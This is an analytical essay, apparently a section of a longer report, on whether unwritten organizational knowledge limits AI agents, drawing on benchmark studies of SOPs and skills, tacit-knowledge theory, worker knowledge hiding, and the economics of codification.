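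Agents lost accuracy mainly in procedures with many branches, where looking ahead helps. In video classification, the share of answers that were both correct and checked fell 22 percentage points, averaged over the four models, when agents received the procedure one step at a time. The same change raised this share by 40 points in detecting falsified web traffic, where some models had largely ignored the full SOP.

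An agent that sees one step at a time also can't compensate for a badly ordered procedure. In a pilot test, the customer-service SOP led the agent to consider escalating a case before checking whether it was already resolved. The agent scored 14 points lower when it received this SOP one step at a time than when it received the full SOP. The record of each step showed where the mistake was, and the gap fell to 4 points after the steps were reordered.

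The measure of whether agents followed the SOP is crude because it ignores the order of the calls and whether the agent used the results. If an agent must call every expected tool to count as following the SOP, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 score worse with step-by-step delivery than before, although Schabert and Peters argue that the benchmark doesn't identify the required tools well enough for such a strict test. Part of the improvement also follows from the design, since the server withholds each step until the agent reports on the previous one. Schabert works for AWS, which promotes SOPs for agents, but the paper discloses these problems.

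Step-by-step delivery multiplied the cost by 2.1 to 2.9. The accounts office might accept the extra cost for payments, where an auditor will want a record of every check, but not for routine questions from suppliers.

### When guidance helps

Guidance seems to help most when it contains information the agent lacks and can't easily find. In SkillsBench, skills raised success rates by 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contains far more programming and mathematics than specialized scientific procedures. The context-file experiments used only programming tasks, where even curated skills help relatively little. A context file is also written for every task in a project, so most of it is irrelevant to any one task, whereas a skill covers one kind of work.

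Precise instructions change what an agent does, but they improve the result only if they contain useful information. The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study followed exact instructions about which tools to use but solved no more tasks. The formal SOPs were just as precise, but they also included thresholds and exceptions missing from the original text.

The evidence on length is mixed. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relation between the length of a context file and agents' success. In SkillsBench, tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. Compact or standard-length skills raised success by about 20 points, compared with 0.7 for the most comprehensive ones. But different tasks came with different skills, so the longest skills may have come with the hardest tasks. An office with a long procedure would do better to test a shorter version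 before adopting it.

The strength of the model matters in more than one way. A weak model may be unable to use good instructions, which could be why Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained so little from skills. A strong model may already know much of what they contain, and it also has less room to improve. Li and colleagues adjust for the second problem by dividing the gain by the share of tasks the model failed without skills:

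normalized gain = (success with skills − success without) ÷ (100% − success without)

With the skills, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, improved from 46.8% to 66.5%. That is a normalized gain of 37% (19.7 ÷ 53.2), so the skills fixed more than a third of its failures. GLM 5.1 gained more points, rising from 32.7% to 58.4%, but its normalized gain was almost the same, at 38%. At least among these 18 combinations, stronger models don't necessarily benefit less.

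Written guidance can also make up for part of the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. MiniMax M2.7 completed 34.9% of the SkillsBench tasks with skills, slightly more than GLM 5.1 did without them. In Schabert and Peters' test, the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, was the only one that gave more answers that were both correct and checked with step-by-step delivery. Its share rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. Kimi K2.5 reached 83.8%, but each such answer cost about 3.5 times as much.

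Better models may eventually need less of this help. The human-curated skills raised GPT-6 Luna's success by 10.9 points in Tao and colleagues' test and GPT-5.5's by 19.7 points in SkillsBench. Both models ran in Codex, but the tests used slightly different sets of tasks and different scoring rules, so the smaller gain doesn't establish a trend. Any such trend would apply mainly to general expertise, such as how to analyse laboratory data, and not to local facts like the landlord's exemption.

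## Why does some knowledge stay unwritten, and can AI extract it anyway?

Knowledge can stay unwritten because people can't put it into words, because they don't want to, or because the organization works better without a fixed rule. An AI model that studies an expert's work may be able to describe what the expert can't explain. It will learn less from a clerk who hides how she works to protect her job. And if an office benefits from flexibility, even a perfect description of its practice could do harm once it becomes a rule.

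Much knowledge stays unwritten for mundane reasons. The accounts office had not written down the bus-depot landlord's exemption because the subject had never come up. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for software that passes knowledge between colleagues, argues that most tacit knowledge goes unshared because employees don't know who could use it, nobody prompts them to share it, and they are busy. If that is right, interviews and prototypes will bring out a good deal of it, though the harder cases will remain.

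### What people cannot say

Polanyi's explanation of why people know more than they can tell begins with attention. A pianist attends to the music while relying on the movements of her fingers, and she may stumble if she starts attending to her fingers. Polanyi calls her awareness of the music "focal" and her awareness of her fingers "subsidiary". Skilled people rely on many details at once without attending to any of them, so they can't list them when asked. An auditor who senses that an invoice is false may be responding to the typeface, the wording, the round sums and many other details, without knowing which made him suspicious.

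Polanyi also doubted that a correct description would be enough. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A rider who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve has to be tighter at low speed. In modern notation, with g for the acceleration due to gravity:

curvature of the path = g × tan(angle of lean) ÷ speed²

On a bicycle, the same lean at half the speed requires a curve four times as tight. A beginner who memorizes this rule will still fall off, because he can't work out the curve and steer in time. More instructions on how to apply the rule wouldn't help, since he would have to apply those too, and at some point he has to just be able to ride.

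This argument is about what one person can tell another. It doesn't rule out learning from examples or building a machine with the same skill. Engineers have built bicycles that balance themselves, and Polanyi thought that apprentices acquire a master's skill by watching him, including rules the master doesn't know.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the example of riding a bicycle has misled people about where the difficulty with tacit knowledge lies. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

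Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because of how they deal with one another. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that a colleague lacks it. The landlord's exemption is an example. Collins had seen the same thing in the 1970s among physicists trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory he studied managed it from published articles alone. Each needed contact with people who had a working laser, and even those people didn't always know which details mattered.

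Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body. Many fast typists, for instance, hit the right keys but can't fill in a blank diagram of the keyboard from memory. Collins thinks that science can explain such skills and that machines can often do the same job differently. For example, an agent that enters payments doesn't need a clerk's typing skill.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people keep up with it by taking part in the group's life. A cyclist needs it to know what drivers in a particular city expect. In the accounts office, it includes how strongly to word a reminder to the only company that will still repair the city's old buses. The right tone depends on last month's quarrel with the company and on what people there currently consider rude. Collins argues that people learn such things only by living among those who know them, and that nobody knows how to build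 a machine that can.

Language models have weakened that last claim. They have learned a lot about tone and manners from text alone, and most would write a good reminder to an ordinary supplier. But the customs they learned show up in the writing of millions of people, while the quarrel with the bus repairers isn't in any model's training data. An agent could read about the quarrel in the staff's email, if they had discussed it there, and would need to keep reading as relations with the firm changed.

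### Inferring know-how from examples

If experts' behaviour shows what they can't put into words, a model might be able to study that behaviour and write the explanation. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in maths tutoring, using 700 exchanges between tutors and primary-school pupils that each ended with a pupil's mistake. Wang and colleagues had assembled the exchanges for an earlier study, in which they recorded how a novice tutor replied to each mistake and asked expert teachers how they would have replied.

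Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors about their reasoning and turned the answers into a three-step guide. The tutor infers the type of error, picks a strategy from a list, and identifies the intention behind that strategy. Cho and colleagues treated this guide as the best explanation experts could give of their own reasoning.

For comparison, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, with both the novice's and the expert's replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. The version of this guide that they later showed to people had eight steps. GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any exchanges and another that was based on the exchanges but limited to three steps.

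Cho and colleagues tested the guides in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes, either with one of the guides or with none. The second involved 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths, divided into five groups of 85 to 99. Four groups read a guide and saw it applied to three example replies, while the fifth saw only the examples. Each person then replied to five mistakes.

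GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also scored the model's replies, but not the people's, for sounding human. The researchers subtracted each score from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guide | Model's gain over having no guide | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three steps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
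| GPT-4o's, without exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from exchanges, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's, from exchanges, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide based on the exchanges beat the experts' own by 0.25 points in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second, and both differences are statistically significant. Novices who used it scored about as well as the experts, but the average gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.78 to 0.61).

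Cho and colleagues take this as confirmation that experts know more than they can tell, and as a sign that language models can help them tell it, but the detailed results support a more modest conclusion. Among the novices, the model's guide had a 0.82-point advantage over the experts' guide for caring, but the difference in usefulness was not significant. The model's guide has tutors begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, and about 60% of the replies written with it opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts had also mentioned encouragement, but their guide lists it as one of many options. The problem looks more like poor organization than knowledge the experts couldn't express, and a good editor might have fixed it.

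GPT-4o did surprisingly well with general tips on correcting students, taken from two university websites. Its overall scores were not significantly different from those it got with the guide based on the exchanges. With the tips, it scored at least as well on caring but 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. The gap in usefulness is the best evidence that the model had learned something specific to teaching maths from the experts' replies.

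The scoring is another weakness. The table's figures and the experts' own scores imply that the experts' replies rated only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without a guide. Either GPT-4o already tutors as well as an expert, or its scores miss what makes an expert's reply better. Eight experienced tutors scored 40 of the replies, and their scores matched GPT-4o's fairly well overall (a rank correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

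The main results held up when Cho and colleagues used a different model, xAI's Grok, for scoring, and when two Claude models from 2025 did the whole job. But the guides from Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, didn't improve its replies. So the method depends on the model's ability, and today's models are much stronger than any of these.

### How far tutoring resembles an office

Some institutional work is much like tutoring. Staff who answer residents' complaints also reply to one message at a time, and a model could learn from the thousands of earlier replies in the archive. But a tutor usually has everything she needs in front of her, and the researchers left out 158 of their 280 test exchanges because the last few messages didn't make the original maths problem clear. An accounts office can't leave out the invoices that make no sense on their own, and it needs unwritten knowledge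 most when handling them.

Good tutoring is also much the same everywhere. GPT-4o's training data presumably included a lot about it, and the examples may mainly have shown the model which advice to put first. Local facts, such as the reason for the landlord's exemption, are different. The office's payment records don't include that reason, and a model that guessed that all landlords are exempt would be wrong about the next landlord.

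*KUPAS MASTER*, the Shanghai company's report on its own software, covers work closer to an institution's. One of its practitioners mediates disputes over workplace injuries and has to know which matters he can settle and which must go to arbitration or a court. The company put 177 professional questions to three versions of an agent. The version without the practitioners' material scored 70.6, the one that could search their raw records scored 79.8, and the one with the experience extracted from those records and from interviews scored 89.6. About half the total gain came from letting the agent search the raw records. The company was scoring its own product, and because it also interviewed the practitioners, the results don't show how much a model could work out from records alone.

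Better evidence comes from customer support, where a company spread its best workers' habits without writing them down as rules. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Its developers had trained it on past conversations to favour the patterns of the most successful workers. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. Workers also kept part of their improvement when the system was down, which suggests that they had learned from it.

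This study measured real work over many months, so it is stronger evidence than the tutoring experiment that AI can pass on skills nobody has written down. But the workers could ignore bad suggestions, so the study doesn't show that the assistant could have done the job alone. Support chats are also unusually easy to learn from because the company records every word, the same problems come up repeatedly, and it soon becomes clear whether the customer is satisfied.

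### Why workers hold back

The best support workers supplied the examples but benefited least from the assistant. Workers in that position may reasonably wonder whether to keep supplying examples.

People hid knowledge at work long before AI. Connelly and colleagues (2012), cited in *Hivemind*, defined "knowledge hiding" as deliberately concealing knowledge from coworkers and found it widespread. Anand and colleagues (2020) traced it to competition, a sense of owning the knowledge, and hostile or abusive treatment.

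Unwritten knowledge can also be a source of power. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the sociologist Michel Crozier described, from his research, factories of the French state tobacco monopoly where rules governed nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and the drawings and repair instructions had disappeared from the plants, so everyone else depended on the maintenance workers' goodwill. The rules for everything else had made their unwritten skill more valuable. An accounts office that gave agents all its routine invoices could likewise end up depending on one clerk who knew the exceptions.

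Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, analyse the problem as one of bargaining. A simplified version has one clerk whose work is worth €100 a day to her employer. Suppose that the two of them split equally whatever the employer gains by keeping her. Without AI, the employer gets nothing if she leaves, so she earns €50. Now the employer trains an agent on records of her work, and the agent alone can produce work worth A euros a day. The employer would lose only 100 − A if she left, so:

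her daily wage = (100 − A) ÷ 2

If the agent can produce €60 worth of work, the worker's wage falls to €20. She is better off hiding enough of what she knows to keep the agent's output low. The employer can't prevent this with a contract that requires her to reveal everything, because it doesn't know what she knows. In the model, it also can't commit today to the wage it will pay once it has the agent.

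When a clerk withholds what she knows, she does her present job less well and her employer gets a worse agent. Under some conditions, the employer would do better to promise never to train AI on its workers' records.

Cullen and colleagues asked workers about remedies, and 70% favoured a right to sell their own data. In the model, this right removes workers' reason to withhold what they know, but it can leave them poorer than they would be without AI. If two clerks both know about the landlord, the office has to buy the information from only one, so each has a reason to undercut the other. Joint ownership avoids this because the office must agree terms with all the clerks together. The model assumes that the clerks agree among themselves, which members of real unions don't always do. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) instead suggests intellectual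 property protection for workers' expertise, as one of nine possible policies.

Some experimental evidence suggests that workers respond this way. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarizes a later draft of *Labor as Capital*, in which 971 people who take paid online surveys watched one of two videos. One video explained that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including their survey answers, and the other left this out. Afterwards, 41% of those who saw the explanation turned down $10 for the use of their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others. The participants gave up real money, but surveys were not necessarily their main job, and $10 is far less than a salary.

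For *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), Song, Zhu and colleagues studied 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources. In June and July 2026, each participant worked through a realistic case from their own profession, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. A model then turned their decisions, reasoning and conversations into a draft skill. The researchers asked 31 participants to let human professionals reuse this material in an organization, and 30 agreed. They asked the other 30 to let AI systems reuse it, and 23 agreed.

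That difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain with so few people. Participants in the AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that comes with their expertise. Five of them mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. They said they would be more willing to share if they received credit and could correct or withdraw their contributions.

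Most people in both experiments still said yes, so withholding may slow codification without preventing it. However, no participant in either study was handing anything over to their own employer, and people whose jobs depend on what only they know have more to lose than the average participant.

### Staff who train their replacements

In China, managers at technology companies increasingly tell staff to document their work so that agents can reproduce it, according to The Insider's *Китайских работников IT-сферы массово заставляют тренировать собственных ИИ-заменителей*, a Russian summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A popular free program called Colleague Skill automates this documentation by loading a person's messages and files from workplace chat applications and writing a manual that an agent can use to imitate that person, including their punctuation. An engineer in Shanghai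 who tried it found the result surprisingly accurate. The program's creator said he meant it as a provocation, in response to layoffs and to companies that ask people to automate themselves.

Koki Xu, a product manager in Beijing, responded with an "anti-distillation" tool that rewrites work instructions so that agents can't use them. It offers light, medium and heavy sabotage, depending on how closely the boss is checking. Financial Express' *Chinese employees using AI to get their colleagues fired* explains that the rewritten document still seems clear and professional to a human reader but leaves out the most important details. A firm that measures codification by counting finished documents would therefore miss the sabotage. Neither article establishes how many people have used the tool in earnest.

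The same article repeats an anecdote about employees who secretly build agents to do their colleagues' work, hoping the colleagues will lose their jobs first. If this is at all common, these employees are like the two clerks who undercut each other. An employee who keeps quiet about how she does her job is less protected when a colleague can describe it.

Meta tried recording its employees' work instead of asking them about it. In April 2026 it began installing software that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen on its American employees' computers. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the purpose was to train agents to use computers more as people do. In an internal memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" under employees' direction.

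By May, flyers in several American offices called the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked staff to sign a petition (TNW, 2026). Meta said it had monitored activity on company machines for years, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. It paused the programme in June, after the system had let the whole company see sensitive data (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended and mentioned both the protests and the leak. Because the pause came right after the leak, the episode is weak evidence that staff can stop such a programme by objecting.

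Recordings of this kind would teach an agent more about operating software than about judgement. Workers can reveal more of their judgement by using an AI assistant in their ordinary work. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from customer support. The assistant drafts an unsuitable reply, and the worker replaces it with one that offers an approved exception to a customer in hardship. The system logs both versions. A quality team makes the worker's version a model answer, which the assistant can look up in similar cases. Developers can then train the system on both replies, and a later assistant may inherit what it learned.

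Nobody in this example asked the worker to explain anything. To keep her knowledge to herself, she would have had to leave the bad reply alone or avoid using the assistant, and either would have made her worse at her job. The correction also becomes harder to trace and remove at each stage. A company can delete a model answer, but it can't reliably remove one worker's influence from a trained model. If she resigns, she keeps her judgement but loses access to the assistant she helped to improve, which the company keeps. Ekelhart and colleagues acknowledge that the company also has a fair claim, since it paid for the work and such knowledge usually draws on colleagues and clients.

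### Practice that rules would spoil

An organization may have good reasons to leave some of its knowledge out of the rules. Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* that every formal order depends on informal practices that its rules don't account for and can't create by themselves. He calls the practical knowledge involved *metis*, a Greek word. In one of his examples, a captain can cross an ocean using general rules of navigation, but near the port a pilot who knows the local currents, sandbars and traffic takes over.

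Planners who ignore unwritten knowledge can destroy what their plans rely on. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce. The new forests were easy to count and harvest, and the first generation of trees grew well. Later generations often did much worse because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety that kept the soil fertile.

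Scott's evidence from the workplace is the work-to-rule strike. In a dispute with the equipment manufacturer Caterpillar, workers gave up the quicker methods they had developed on the job and went back to the procedures the company's engineers had specified, knowing this would slow production and lower quality. Parisian taxi drivers have used the same tactic by obeying every traffic regulation, which brings the streets to a standstill. In such strikes, workers follow every rule and the work still slows or stops, so the rules alone can't be what normally keeps it going.

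An agent that followed the accounts office's original four-sentence procedure to the letter would be permanently on a work-to-rule strike, without meaning to be.

These strikes are good evidence that existing rules leave out a lot, but they don't prove Scott's larger claim. Strikers choose the most damaging reading of the rules, and they need inside knowledge to find it. Many rulebooks also exist mainly to assign blame after an accident, so nobody expected people to follow them exactly. Better rules might leave out less, as the formal procedures that raised agents' scores by 22 points did.

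Some practices, however, would change if anyone wrote them down. Suppose the city charges a fee for late payment of parking fines, but the clerks waive it when a payment arrives a day or two late. If the office published this as a two-day grace period, people would treat the second day as the new deadline, and some would soon pay a day or two after that. If the office instead told an agent to waive the fee "when reasonable", the agent would have to decide without the clerks' sense of who is struggling and who is taking advantage. The clerks might have trouble explaining that sense, and they might not want to explain it to an auditor.

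### What written rules protect

The clerks' discretion appeals less to someone who paid a day late and got no waiver. An unwritten exemption is available to people who know about it or whom the staff like. Max Weber, the sociologist who gave the classic account of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, thought its great achievement was to treat cases "without regard for persons".

The political scientist Jo Freeman made a similar argument about the American women's movement in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s. Groups that rejected formal rules still had informal ones, but only insiders knew them, so newcomers couldn't challenge decisions or even find out who was making them.

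Discretion can produce very different outcomes for people with similar cases. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared asylum decisions in the United States. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Individual cases differ, but not nearly enough to explain that gap. Both judges were applying the same written law, so a written rule alone doesn't guarantee equal treatment. It does give applicants something to appeal to and researchers a standard for comparing judges.

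Written rules also make an organization less dependent on particular people. The accounts office will lose track of the landlord's exemption when the man at the next desk retires, unless he has told someone. Crozier's factories would have run better with the repair manuals back on the shelf, whether or not the maintenance workers wanted them there. Scott himself doesn't regret every loss of practical knowledge, and points out that once people had matches, few needed to know how to make fire with flint.

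An office can sometimes record discretionary decisions instead of replacing them with a fixed rule. For example, it could let a named officer waive late fees but require her to record each waiver with a reason. She could still use her judgement, and a resident who was refused could ask how she had treated others. A model could also later try to infer her practice from the records, so she might hesitate to write candid reasons.

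## Does the barrier shrink because organizations adapt to agents?

The barrier probably shrinks for common work, because agents give organizations a reason to write down practices that staff used to pass on in conversation. It will shrink more slowly for rare cases, since few organizations gain much from documenting them in advance. People disagree most about how long the adaptation will take.

Before language models existed, economists already disagreed about whether knowledge stays unwritten because nobody can put it into words or because writing it down takes more effort than it is worth. The barrier would shrink as writing becomes easier or more useful only if the second explanation is right.

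### Codification as an economic choice

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that whether a group codifies what it knows "will depend on the perceived costs and benefits". They thought their colleagues had begun to call any unwritten knowledge "tacit" without asking whether somebody could have written it down.

Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, explains how they classify knowledge. They ask whether a group has a "codebook", an authorized reference that its members can use to interpret messages and settle questions. They set aside knowledge that nobody could ever articulate as "not very interesting", which leaves four situations:

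- The group has a codebook and uses it openly.
- A codebook exists, but members know it so well that they never open it. An outsider would see no documents and might wrongly conclude that the knowledge is tacit.
- No codebook exists, and nobody has needed one because everyone agrees. Cowan and colleagues consider this common in large organizations.
- No codebook exists and people disagree. Someone with authority can then create one. Without such a person, the group often ends up following a "guru".

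The accounts office never recorded the bus-depot landlord's exemption because nobody disagreed about it. Once an agent rejects his invoice, the office has to decide whether the exemption stands, and the finance manager has the authority to put that decision in writing. Someone may find that the old lease, which nobody had opened for years, explains the arrangement.

The cost of codification can change too. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide codification into building a model of the practice, creating a language for it and writing the messages. They argued that recent technical changes had generally made this work cheaper, and had made the results more valuable by helping them spread. Language models most obviously reduce the cost of writing the messages, and agents are a new kind of reader. Rising wages can also encourage codification,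 as when competition for scarce programmers gave software firms a stronger incentive to standardize their methods and codify what their developers knew.

Cowan and Foray add that codification may be path-dependent, because later steps build on earlier ones. If the accounts office first describes its payments supplier by supplier, reorganizing those descriptions by type of contract later may be expensive.

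### What codification leaves behind

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, answered with three objections. One is that economists must separate knowledge about the world ("know-what") from skill ("know-how"). Knowing that the landlord needs no order number is know-what. Negotiating a new lease with him takes know-how, and a page of advice wouldn't supply much of it.

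They also object to dividing knowledge into codifiable and non-codifiable kinds. Most useful knowledge is a mixture of both, and people can rarely write down a whole body of it without losing some of its original character. Finally, they reject what they see as an implicit assumption that codification is always progress.

Langlois (2001), in *Knowledge, consumption, and endogenous growth*, argues that anyone can in principle create a codebook, but that it will never capture everything its users know. A Chinese textbook, for example, relies largely on students practising away from the book. He also doubts that modern economies codify a growing share of their knowledge, because understanding more text can require more unwritten knowledge. *Ulysses* has far more words than the picture book *Where the Wild Things Are*, but its readers also need to know far more that isn't on the page.

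Whether an instruction is useful also depends on what the agent reading it already knows. Mina (2010) points out in *Knowledge and the Evolving Economy* that a message has no use outside its author's mind until someone can decode and interpret it. An agent needs no explanation of what a lease is, but it would not understand "handle this one like the depot" without being told how the depot was handled.

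These objections limit the economic argument without refuting it. Langlois agrees with Cowan and colleagues that incentives help determine how much people codify. They disagree about what remains after people have written down everything worth writing down, and neither side measured it. An organization that uses agents can also apply a less demanding test than a philosopher would. Its document can omit some of what the clerk knows, as long as an agent that reads it pays the right invoices.

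Langlois also points out that organizations can build knowledge into machines and institutions so that people no longer need to describe it, or even to have it. His example of an institution that needs few explicit messages is a basketball team, whose players can run a complicated attack with a few gestures. Similarly, if the payment software had a built-in approval limit, or the landlord had an order number, nobody in the accounts office would have to remember a rule. This strengthens the case that the barrier can shrink, because an organization can become easier for agents to run without codifying more of what its staff know.

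### When is a procedure worth writing?

A simple rule can show how costs and benefits decide what an organization writes down. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration, and none of these economists proposed them. An organization should codify a practice when:

n × (p₁ − p₀) × v × T > c + m × T

- n is the number of times a month that agents would use the document.
- p₁ and p₀ are the agents' success rates with and without it.
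- v is the value of one success.
- T is the number of months the organization expects to use the document.
- c is the cost of writing it.
- m is the monthly cost of keeping it up to date.

Suppose a company is considering a written procedure for customer refunds that would raise its agents' success rate by 16 percentage points, about the average gain from skills in SkillsBench. Each success is worth $10. Writing the procedure costs $2,000 and upkeep costs $100 a month, or $3,200 in the first year. If AI drafting cuts the writing cost to $200 and upkeep to $50 a month, the total falls to $800.

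| Uses a month | Benefit over a year | Written by hand ($3,200) | Drafted by AI ($800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $3,840 | Worth writing | Worth writing |
| 100 | $1,920 | Not worth writing | Worth writing |
| 5 | $96 | Not worth writing | Not worth writing |

The break-even point falls from 167 uses a month to 42. If many of the company's procedures are used between 42 and 167 times a month, documenting a large part of its work could become worthwhile at once. The barrier might then fall abruptly in some organizations after years of little apparent change.

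The assumed savings may be too large, however. Bandara and colleagues report that AI tools have made agent workflows much cheaper to build, so the bottleneck is now understanding the work and deciding what to delegate. This account comes from experience with client organizations rather than a controlled test, but it is plausible. Suppose $1,500 of the original $2,000 paid for interviews and settling disagreements among staff. If AI saves 90% of the remaining $500, the document still costs $1,550 to write. Even with the cheaper upkeep, the company would need 112 uses a month to break even, so it would not document a procedure used 100 times a month.

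Organizations will codify common work first and rare exceptions last if everything else is equal, but often it isn't. The landlord sends only one invoice a month, yet an agent that doesn't know about him will nearly always get it wrong, so the document's gain is close to 1 instead of 0.16. Even at €800 a year, recording his exemption would be worthwhile if each correct payment were worth more than €67, and a missed rent payment could easily cost more than that.

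Adding his exemption would also cost far less than €800, because the office already has a procedure to add it to. As Kimble explains, a group with an established codebook has already paid for most of the work. An office that knows about an exception like this one therefore has little reason to leave it out. The exceptions most likely to stay unwritten are ones that come up once in several years, that nobody remembers, or that haven't happened yet.

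### Do the rare cases decide who is in control?

Suppose the city's finance director is in hospital when a contractor threatens to abandon a half-built bridge. The mayor wants to pay him from the reserve fund, but the rules require the director's signature. Who can sign instead may depend on an unwritten understanding between the deputy director and the council leader. An agent could pay ordinary invoices perfectly for years without learning about that understanding.

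The German jurist Carl Schmitt based a theory of the state on such moments, and opened *Political Theology* (1922) by claiming that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. If he was right, organizations could codify nearly all their everyday work without becoming much easier to take over.

But high stakes can make very rare events worth documenting. Suppose the city expects an emergency like this once in 20 years, a bad decision would cost it €5 million, and a written rule would raise the chance of a good decision by 50 percentage points. The expected benefit is then €125,000 a year (5% × 0.5 × €5 million), which would pay for a lot of writing. Governments and companies do record emergency powers, lines of succession and lists of people who may sign, often after an argument about them. This fits Cowan and colleagues' view that disputes create a demand for codebooks. However, people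 seldom get to test such documents, so the assumed improvement is largely a guess.

Control of routine work is also a form of power. Whoever directs nearly all of a city's payments can withhold money from a department without waiting for an emergency. Staff who stop handling ordinary cases may also lose the skills they need for unusual ones. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial control rooms, where machines handled normal operation and out-of-practice operators had to take over when something went wrong.

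Unwritten knowledge of rare cases may therefore protect better against a complete takeover than against a gradual gain in influence. This protection could also weaken as people retire or lose practice, even if nobody writes that knowledge down.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the benefit of a document as constant, but documents go out of date. Suppose the refund procedure gets no upkeep and its benefit falls by two percentage points every month. The benefit starts at 16 points and reaches zero in the ninth month. After that, the procedure does harm because agents follow outdated instructions. At 200 uses a month, the procedure is worth $1,200 over the year instead of $3,840. The company would lose money on the $2,000 it paid for the text, and would have done better to spend another $1,200 on upkeep.

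Some kinds of knowledge take little work to keep up to date, and others take a great deal. Kimble reports the view that investment in a codebook brings increasing returns if the subject is stable, as with a physical process, but not if people keep renegotiating what they mean. Recording how the office deals with its touchy bus repairers would be, in his words, "chasing a moving target". Each addition to a codebook also has to fit with what is already there, so the work of keeping it consistent can increase as it grows.

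Staff will also develop new informal practices around the agents. Clerks might learn that the payment agent queries any invoice that mentions a "deposit", and start asking suppliers to use another word. They might agree among themselves to release certain held payments without reading the agent's warning, because it is usually wrong. A month after the office finished writing its procedures, the procedures would again leave out something every clerk knows.

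Kimble cites a related case from research on the copier company Xerox. Xerox's early knowledge-management projects recorded how the company thought people should do their work and ignored the practical knowledge they actually used, which later turned out to be vital.

Agents leave better records than people. Liu observes that the logs of several agents working together make their routines "unusually visible", since they show each step of planning, searching and checking. A company could use these logs to find habits that have formed among the agents. The logs would show only part of what the clerks do. For example, a log might record that a clerk released a payment, but not that the clerks had agreed among themselves to ignore the warning.

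Some of the current surge in documentation may also be temporary. Langlois discusses Cowan and Foray's remark that organizations in the middle of a change may codify too much. Old habits no longer fit, so people have to explain to one another what they could once take for granted. Once the new arrangement settles, they can leave more unsaid. If this happens with agents, a count of new procedures and context files will overstate how much the barrier has permanently shrunk.

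Better agents may need fewer documents. Suppose agents complete 60% of refunds without the written procedure and 76% with it, and that a new model completes 70% without it and still 76% with it. At 100 uses a month, the procedure's benefit falls from $1,920 to $720 a year, which is less than the $800 cost of even the AI-drafted version, so the company would stop maintaining it. The barrier can therefore shrink while the amount of documentation also falls.

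A better model would still lack local facts such as the reason for the landlord's exemption, though it might notice the gap sooner and ask someone. If it also learned on the job, as Patel expects future agents to do, it could keep the answer in its own memory. Staff might then still have no written record of the answer, so a new clerk would not know it even though the agent did.

Using a document also has a cost. Liu calls the cost of making a task's context usable when work passes between agents, tools and people the "contextual transaction cost". It includes the extra text a model must process, information lost in summaries, and the effort of checking and supervising. The refund procedure adds 0.16 successes per use, and each success is worth $10, so each use brings in $1.60. If the extra processing and checking cost 30 cents per use, the year's benefit at 200 uses a month falls to $3,120,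 which is less than the $3,200 cost of writing and maintaining the procedure by hand.

Finally, the rule assumes a single decision-maker who receives all the benefits and bears all the costs. Workers may hold back what they know because the gains go to their employer. The employer may also hesitate, because competitors can copy a written method more easily than a habit. Kimble notes that this is why many management scholars regard tacit knowledge as a firm's most important strategic asset. A company whose advantage comes from an unusual way of working might choose not to write it down, even if agents could use it.

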